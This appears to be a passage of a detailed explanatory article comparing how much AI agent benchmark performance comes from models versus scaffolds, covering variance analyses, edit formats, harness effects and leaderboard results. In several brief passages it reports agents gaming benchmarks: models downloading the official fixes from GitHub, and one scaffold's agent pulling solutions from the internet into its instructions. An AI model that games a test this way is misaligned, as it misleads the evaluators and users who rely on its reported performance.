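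The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8%. But OpenAI had also updated the underlying model and ran it at a higher reasoning effort, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training on compaction. Training also hasn't completely replaced the scaffold. In Bolin's later account, Codex still starts the compaction when the prompt reaches a certain length.

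Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a better-documented example of delegation to sub-agents. Moonshot has disclosed that it used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public industrial system in its collection whose developer had disclosed this. Claude Code can also use sub-agents, but the survey doesn't count this as evidence that Anthropic trained Claude this way.

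In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which can create sub-agents and assign them tasks. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. If Moonshot had trained everything together, it couldn't have told from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a sub-agent had made a mistake.

Training still needed some help at first. An orchestrator can fall into doing all the work itself, and one that gets a reward for creating sub-agents may create lots of them for no good reason. Moonshot therefore used a reward with three parts:

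$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

$r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ depends on the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted.

It also limited the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. That makes 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest task into two equal halves, the number of critical steps falls to 16. Adding sub-agents without shortening the longest task would bring no benefit.

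Moonshot advertises that its Kimi system works "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows", which describes how it operates after training. During training, Moonshot's engineers encouraged parallel work through the extra rewards and tasks they designed to be difficult for a single agent.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with its swarm of sub-agents. A single agent with a simple rule for discarding old history scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement was possible without the swarm. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many pieces of information, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster.

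These results compare a swarm with a single agent. They don't show how much the training contributed, which would require a comparison with an orchestrator that had only been given a good prompt.

### Do the old prompts still help?

If models have learned to reason step by step, chain-of-thought prompts should no longer be necessary. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, using three small models from 2024 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model that is good at reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without an emphasis on reasoning.

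| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The examples helped Llama a great deal but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. When the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, it did about as well as it had without examples (83.6%), which suggests that the unfamiliar human style caused the drop. Pushkin and colleagues think that a model that already reasons well gets distracted when it has to adapt to someone else's writing style. The general sentence still helped all three models, raising Llama's score by 14 points and the others' by only about two.

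Formatting can distort such tests. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for its answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when the researchers had it state the final answer separately.

Larger reasoning models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek found that worked examples consistently made R1 perform worse, and it advises users to just describe the problem. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Meincke and colleagues that explicit chain-of-thought prompts bring minimal benefit to reasoning models. Salah and Muneer also tested xAI's Grok-4.1, whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off, on 39 olympiad-level problems at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

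With reasoning on, Grok succeeded in 87 of 156 attempts with a plain prompt and 85 of 156 with an instruction to work step by step. Salah and Muneer recommend different prompts for different temperatures, but the differences they found were never larger than three problems, and they ran each problem only once per setting. Turning reasoning on had a much clearer effect than changing the prompt, which was no substitute for what the model had learned in training. Across both prompts, Grok succeeded in 23 of 312 attempts without reasoning and 172 of 312 with it.

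All of these tests use mathematics, so they don't show whether an agent still needs instructions about a company's files or tools.

### What stays outside the weights

Trained models now make many of the decisions about when to use a tool, but other software still has to carry out the action. A Search-R1 model writes the query, and a search engine finds the pages, including ones published after the model was trained. K2.5 had extensive agentic training, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, still rose from 30.1% without tools to 50.2% with them.

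Storage remains outside the model too. The files an agent edits, its logs and the shortened history from compaction must be stored where the next model call can reach them. A swarm also needs software to keep each sub-agent's context separate and pass useful results back to the orchestrator.

Voting over several answers also still helps, even though training has made each attempt much better. When DeepSeek sampled 16 answers from R1-Zero and took the most common one, the model's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

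Permissions are different because they are supposed to hold even when the model makes a bad decision. Codex runs in a sandbox that by default lets it write files only in its workspace and blocks network access. OpenAI kept those limits for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and recommends that developers leave them on, partly because text from the web can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent.

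## How much of agent performance is due to the model and how much to the scaffold?

Researchers have tested this by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, with very different results. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that scores varied almost eight times as much between scaffolds as between models. In October, Liu and Han (2026) reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that switching scaffolds usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold. Both teams used SWE-bench Verified. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they compared, because a variance describes only the ones included.

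### Splitting the variance

In a full grid, where every model runs in every scaffold, each score is a sum of four parts:

$$B(M, H) = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_H + \gamma_{MH}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_M$ is how far model $M$'s own average is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_H$ is the same for scaffold $H$. The interaction $\gamma_{MH}$ is whatever remains. It is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than their separate averages predict. The variance, which is the average squared distance from $\mu$, then splits exactly:

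$$\text{Var}(B) = \text{Var}(\alpha) + \text{Var}(\beta) + \text{Var}(\gamma)$$

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds, with these results in percent:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Scaffold mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

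The scaffold means are 4.9 points below, 0.1 below and 5.1 above the overall mean of 58.1. Squaring these distances and averaging them gives a scaffold variance of 16.7. The model means are all within a point of 58.1, so the model variance is 0.6. The total variance of the nine scores is 19.0, which leaves 1.8 for the interaction. The scaffold therefore accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. An example of the interaction is GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold, which scored 65.5 rather than the 63.2 predicted from its model and scaffold means.

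Zhang and colleagues calculated their headline ratio of 7.8 slightly differently. They averaged each model's variance across the scaffolds (18.5) and divided it by the average of each scaffold's variance across the models (2.4). *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that both averages include the interaction between model and scaffold. Here the interaction contributes 1.8 to each. Without it, the averages would be 16.7 and 0.6, and the ratio would be about 30.

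### What went into the table

Zhang and colleagues' claim only concerns models of comparable strength, so they chose these models, which were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This choice makes a small model variance very likely.

The scaffolds differ widely by design. The minimal one adds every step to the history, never retries a failed tool call and accepts an empty patch. The improved one summarises older steps, looks up the relevant ones, retries failed calls and rejects empty patches. The full one also has the model check its work after each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks twice with each scaffold.

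The paper doesn't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere. It stresses that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine possible comparisons. Three of those reversals involve a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

All nine scores are also rather low. Liu and Han ran a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on almost the whole benchmark in the bare loop of *mini-swe-agent*, and it solved about 67% of the tasks, a higher score than any of these pairs. The scores may be low partly because Zhang and colleagues limited every run to 50 steps and every response to 4,096 tokens. In their logs, models in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps or lost track of earlier information. Some of the full scaffold's benefit may have come from helping models cope with limits that most agents don't face.

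The two runs in each pair differ by at most one point, which is surprisingly close. Liu and Han found that rerunning one model on most of SWE-bench Verified changed the outcome of 6 to 8% of tasks. If six tasks in 100 flip at random, the two scores typically differ by two or three points. It isn't clear why Zhang and colleagues' runs varied so much less.

### Large effects

Zhang and colleagues also cite results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The two scaffolds differ in their tools, context management and way of running code, so the difference in scores can't be traced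 to any one of these.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed Holistic Agent Leaderboard data on the accuracy and cost of 18 models across benchmarks in software, web browsing, science and other areas. Most benchmarks have a specialist scaffold and a generalist one, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

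They then used a regression to compare the influence of models and scaffolds. They measured accuracy $p$ on a logit scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which treats a rise from 94% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 51%. The starting regression predicted this value from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, and explained about half the variance (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). They then tried adding a term for each model and, separately, a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the prediction more.

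This result concerns accuracy at a given cost rather than accuracy alone. Better models usually cost more per token, so the cost term may already account for some of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. Gundlach and colleagues mention this problem and warn that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

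Some models do much worse in the generalist scaffold than in one built for coding. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The gaps may be this large mostly because the generalist scaffold is unsuited to repairing software. A developer choosing between two good coding scaffolds wouldn't face a gap of that size.

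Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and registered his hypotheses in advance. He tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was the simple ReAct loop, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before executing it. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, when Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

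That figure excludes attempts that crashed because of a bug on the provider's side. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The crashed attempts weren't a random sample. The bug occurred when the model tried to fetch a web page and got an error, so the true gap may be between the two figures.

ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that his comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the tools and the loop design. In his statistical model, the two planning scaffolds improved Opus's chances by nearly the same amount, as one would expect if the tools caused much of the gain.

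Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem and still shows a large effect for one model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the five, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first, well below its scores in the other scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores varied across scaffolds by only four points on the easier questions and six on the harder ones. Even those small gaps are hard to interpret, because random variation alone would create some gap between the best and worst scores.

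Starace expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the scaffold. Excluding crashed attempts, this held for the three Claude models on easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. All five models ran with their reasoning mode off, though, so the planning scaffolds may have provided some of what reasoning normally would.

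### Small effects

In February 2026, METR checked whether its time horizons were too low because it used its own general-purpose scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is METR's more elaborate scaffold, in which one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate them.

METR then used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, Triframe was better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

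Claude Code and Codex might have done better under other conditions. Their developers designed them for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. METR also thinks the GPT-5-Codex model might use Codex much better, though it doubts this would more than double the time horizon. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result, so a lack of tokens probably wasn't the problem.

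Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | about 840,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |

The scaffolds differed by at most 8 points for a given model, and the models by 4 to 10 points for a given scaffold. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, most of these gaps could easily be chance. (The paper's own counts of solved tasks are one or two lower than these percentages imply in four of the six cases.)

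The roughly fortyfold difference in tokens is far too large to be chance. It wouldn't necessarily mean a fortyfold bill, as Vats and Golev suggest. An agent resends most of its history at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In Liu and Han's data, one vendor charged 29% of the normal price for such text and another 3%. Goose also reports its tokens differently from the other two scaffolds, which could account for part of the gap.

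Office work shows a similar pattern. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in Excel, and ran each of three scaffolds three times. Scores ranged from 52.9 to 53.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 54.5 to 56.7 with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2, the slowest scaffold took 81% longer than the fastest but did not score higher.

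*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found a gap of 16.8 points between the best and worst of twelve models in one scaffold. With GPT-5.5 held fixed, five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points, and with Opus 4.7, three scaffolds spanned 7.2. The paper concludes that the spread between models is roughly three times the spread between scaffolds, but twelve models would usually span more than three or five scaffolds even if both varied equally. Twelve draws from a normal distribution span about 3.3 standard deviations on average, five span 2.3 and three span 1.7. Dividing each gap by the matching figure gives a standard deviation of 5.2 points for models, against 2.1 for scaffolds with GPT-5.5 and 4.3 with Opus 4.7. The model still matters more, but with Opus the two are fairly close.

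### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Few of these studies measured how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han did, running seven models in Claude Code, *mini-swe-agent* and OpenCode and repeating many of the runs. They cut off the agents' internet access because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their early attempts.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model and scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and *mini-swe-agent* across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code adds about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to every step, compared with about 800 for *mini-swe-agent*.

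Liu and Han also show that a single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first run. In the second, *mini-swe-agent* was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some of the scaffold effects were large. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other scaffolds. Many of the model's responses reached the maximum length, and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat *mini-swe-agent* by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Averaging over models would hide both effects, because they go in opposite directions.

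With 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, so Liu and Han could have missed other effects of that size for single models. On the larger set, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Applying the variance calculation to Liu and Han's scores on the larger set gives nearly the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. The model accounts for 94% of the variance, the scaffold for 2% and the interaction for 4%. (Claude Opus 5.5's scores cover only 391 of the tasks, which shouldn't matter much.) Scores vary about 16 times as much between models as between scaffolds when the variation is calculated the way Zhang and colleagues do it.

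The main reason is that the models Liu and Han tested are much further apart. Their averages run from 69% for Qwen3.6-35B to 94% for Opus 5.5, compared with 57% to 59% in the other table. The scaffolds also differ less. The average variance across scaffolds is 5.4, compared with 18.5 in the other table, even though the 5.4 includes chance variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold more likely did badly because of particular choices, such as how it handled errors or its low step limit, than because it was minimal. *mini-swe-agent* is also minimal, with no way of shortening the history, yet it did as well as Claude Code on average.

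Some studies measure how well a scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites results from Claw-SWE-Bench in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. According to Liu and Han, one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This gap matters to anyone using the badly connected version, but it is weak evidence about the scaffold's design.

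The shares also depend on whether the calculation includes differences between tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed results from several benchmarks together and attributed about 33% of the variance to individual task difficulty and 26% to differences between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the tasks first, so their 88% is a share of a total that excludes variance from task difficulty.

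The controlled studies on coding tasks suggest that, with the same model, mature and correctly connected scaffolds usually score within about five points of each other. Larger gaps often have an identifiable cause, such as a missing tool or a response that stops halfway. The scaffold affects an agent's cost much more reliably than it affects accuracy.

### From one model generation to the next

This evidence doesn't settle why agents have improved over time, but comparing models in the same scaffold helps. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, *mini-swe-agent* used essentially the same simple loop to score 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released these models in February and November 2025.

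Suppose Zhang and colleagues had included an older model that was 24 points below the average of their three models in every scaffold. It would have scored about 29%, 34% and 39%. The scaffolds would help this model just as much as the others, moving it by ten points, but the variance would look completely different:

| Models in the calculation | Share due to model | Share due to scaffold | Interaction | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
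|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' three | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |
| The same three and the older one | 86% | 13% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Liu and Han's four | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.06 |

Adding one row for an older model changes the ratio of the variances from almost eight to one in favour of scaffolds to six to one in favour of models. The two variances would be equal if the older model were only nine points below the average, which is three to four months of progress at the leaderboard's pace of 24 points in nine months. So the scaffold can account for most of the difference between agents that compete today if their models are nearly tied, but models account for most of the improvement over even a single year.

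Scaffolds improve over time too, so a fair account of growth should also keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold's age. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, the number of the 45 hardest tasks it solved changed by at most one. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model fixed, the releases did not significantly improve the score but nearly doubled the number of tokens used. Neither test shows a gain close to 24 points, though neither is conclusive, because 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate gain and a newer scaffold might be better at things these benchmarks don't measure.

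Part of the 24-point difference comes from model tier rather than generation, because Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line and the other model is mid-range. The two models may also have used different versions of *mini-swe-agent*, which has had several releases.

The benchmarks have faults too. SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro use problems from public repositories, and the official fixes are often online. A newer model may have seen more of those fixes in training, and the downloads in Liu and Han's early runs show that an agent with web access may look them up. Opus 5.5 also solves about 94% of the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified with any of the three scaffolds, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

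Testing every model in the same bare loop probably exaggerates how much the best available agents have improved, because older models relied more on elaborate scaffolds. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a bare loop, which is about 15 points above the higher score and 44 above the lower one.

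## Why do models work better in some scaffolds than in others?

A scaffold that suits one model can be a poor choice for another, as OpenCode was in Liu and Han's tests.

Training is one likely reason a model works better in some scaffolds than in others. End-to-end training happens inside a particular scaffold and rewards the model for succeeding there. The model picks up general skills such as debugging, but it also learns that scaffold's tool names, its format for editing files, the layout of its context and the signal that ends a run. This scaffold-specific knowledge may be useless or harmful in other scaffolds. Engineers then adjust the scaffold to suit the model, which makes the fit closer.

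### How OpenAI matches Codex to its models

OpenAI documents this more openly than most companies. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 trained further for coding and intended for use in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) warns developers that they can't simply swap it in for GPT-5. The guide recommends giving the model only a terminal and `apply_patch`, OpenAI's own editing tool, "to match the training distribution", meaning the kind of tools and text the model worked with in training.

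OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers later models, gives much more detailed advice. If a command produces a very long output, the scaffold should keep only 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end. If the model makes several tool calls at once, the scaffold should list all the calls before any of the results. A developer who wants a special tool for listing folders should make its name, arguments and output resemble those of the ordinary terminal command, because OpenAI trained the model mainly with a terminal.

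Stopping signals can cause worse problems. Many models write a short progress message, which OpenAI calls a preamble, before a tool call. GPT-5-Codex doesn't, and OpenAI warns that asking it for one will probably make it stop before the task is done. This is probably because Codex treats a message without a tool call as the end of the run. GPT-5.3-Codex can write preambles, but it labels each message as commentary or a final answer. The scaffold has to store these labels and send them back with the history, and OpenAI says dropping them can significantly reduce performance.

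Developers can also work around a model's habits. OpenAI describes a model that kept running the version-control program git through the terminal, although the developer wanted it to use a dedicated tool. Adding a tool that behaved just like git, and telling the model to use only that tool, solved the problem. OpenAI also suggests making the results of an unfamiliar search tool look different from those of the usual one, so that the model doesn't return to its old habits.

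Anthropic's case is less clear. According to its *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude Code is based on a shell and a text editor, the same two tools Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to score 49% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Anthropic recommends tools that Claude already understands well, but it doesn't say there that it trained Claude inside Claude Code. People used shells long before anyone built an agent, so Claude could have learned a lot about them from ordinary text.

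### The same edit in three formats

Editing a file is a good example of how much the interface can matter. Suppose a function should report that a list is full when it reaches its limit, but someone wrote `>` where `>=` belongs. In OpenAI's patch format, the model marks the line to remove with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign, and includes some unchanged lines to show where the edit goes:

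```text
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: list.js
@@
 function isFull(items, limit) {
-  return items.length > limit;
+  return items.length >= limit;
 }
*** End Patch
```

Claude Code uses string replacement. The model gives the old text and the new text:

```text
old: "  return items.length > limit;"
new: "  return items.length >= limit;"
```

This is easier to write, but the old text must match the file exactly, including every space, and occur only once.

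The security researcher Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposed a third format, which he calls hashline. When the model reads a file, the scaffold puts a tag in front of each line, made up of the line number and a short code calculated from the line's content:

```text
1:7c|function isFull(items, limit) {
2:e2|  return items.length > limit;
3:0b|}
```

The model can now ask to replace line `2:e2` with the corrected text, without copying the old line. If the line has changed in the meantime, its code will normally no longer match and the scaffold rejects the edit. (The codes in this example are invented.)

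Bölük compared the three formats on 180 small repairs, with three runs of each. He took files from React, a widely used programming library, introduced a bug such as a swapped operator, and described the problem to the model in plain English. Only the edit tool differed between conditions.

The patch format did worst with nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%, which fits the idea that a model has to practise this format. Switching from patches to hashline raised Grok Code Fast 1's success rate from 6.7% to 68.3%. Bölük found that hashline also matched or beat string replacement for most models, but the gains were much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gained 5 points to reach 78.3%.

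The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work than in these repairs. The description specified which file and function contained the bug, so making the edit was most of the task. In a longer task, the model might just need to retry a failed edit.

The result also shows that a new format can work better than a familiar one if it is easier for the model to use. Bölük had only just built hashline, so the models are unlikely to have trained on it, yet most did at least as well with it as with string replacement.

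### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Another large gap appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

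In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting:

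| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helps in the Standard harness, presumably because the model has to work out much of the game again at each step. Extra reasoning makes almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. The Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

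OpenAI had already blamed the harness for much of a low score in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning and continue from summaries. When it turned both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level.

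ARC Prize considers both results meaningful and now publishes both scores. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from training, because the Standard harness also gives the model less information. Almost anyone would play worse if they forgot their reasoning after every move. If Astra does no private reasoning at the setting in the table's bottom row, then preserving its reasoning can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would have to come from keeping more of the game's history available.

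Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, also reports a large gain from scaffolding, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in its scaffold compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this self-reported result holds up on the same games, a third-party scaffold can produce an even larger gain than a model developer's own features.

The model also made a large difference. In the Standard harness, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by another 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so credited the model with both gains.

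### Does a developer's own scaffold always win?

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in any of the nine other scaffolds listed by Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. It scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own scaffold, and 81.8% in the open-source scaffold ForgeCode, which ranked first. If training inside a scaffold were decisive, Claude should have done best in Claude Code.

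ForgeCode's developers adapted it to the mistakes models make. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, ForgeCode simplifies the format of tool calls, reminds the model when it has read only part of a file, and requires a review before the model submits its work.

But the 24-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much better ForgeCode was. The Terminal-Bench team found several attempts in which ForgeCode's agent had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in its own instructions, and rescored those attempts. By late April, Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* listed a score of 79.8%, possibly because of this correction.

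Faults in the benchmark also lowered Claude Code's score. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1, some of which had tests that didn't match the instructions or too few computing resources. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the most of any combination the team reported, which would put it at about 70%. But the order of the agents barely changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions across 19 agents, where 1 would mean an identical order. So Claude Code probably still trailed the best scaffolds, but by less than the original scores suggest.

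On the corrected benchmark, the benchmark team itself ran several models in both their native scaffold (the one from the model's developer) and Terminus 2. These are the scores from a copy of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard from summer 2026:

| Model | Native scaffold | Terminus 2 | Native advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
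| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so most of these gaps, taken individually, could be due to chance. But all four OpenAI and Anthropic models scored higher in their native scaffold, which suggests that it gives them a small advantage. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in Google's scaffold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

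Even this advantage depends on which scaffold is used for comparison. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives 82.7% for Opus 4.8 in *mini-swe-agent*, a figure from Anthropic. That is almost four points higher than the model's score in Claude Code, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. METR likewise found no clear benefit from using Claude Code or Codex instead of its own scaffolds.

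A native scaffold also has to get users' permission, show them what is happening and keep costs down, while a benchmark scaffold can be designed solely to solve the tasks. And any developer can give models a tool they are very familiar with, the shell.

### When the model outgrows the scaffold

A scaffold built for one model can also suit its successor poorly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it approached the end of its context window, which the engineers called "context anxiety". They changed the scaffold to clear the context and let the model start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, so the resets had become "dead weight".

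Components can become useful in the same way. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A team that had tested compaction only with Sonnet 4.5 might have thrown it out just before it started to work. (The newer models were probably better at the searches too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of compaction.)

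Vercel, a web-hosting company, found that a scaffold can hold a model back. Its employees ask an internal agent questions about company data, and the agent answers them by writing database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* lists 17 tools in the old version, including ones for finding relevant tables, planning a query and checking its syntax. Engineers had added them because they expected the model to get lost or invent table names. The engineers also had to readjust the system whenever the model changed.

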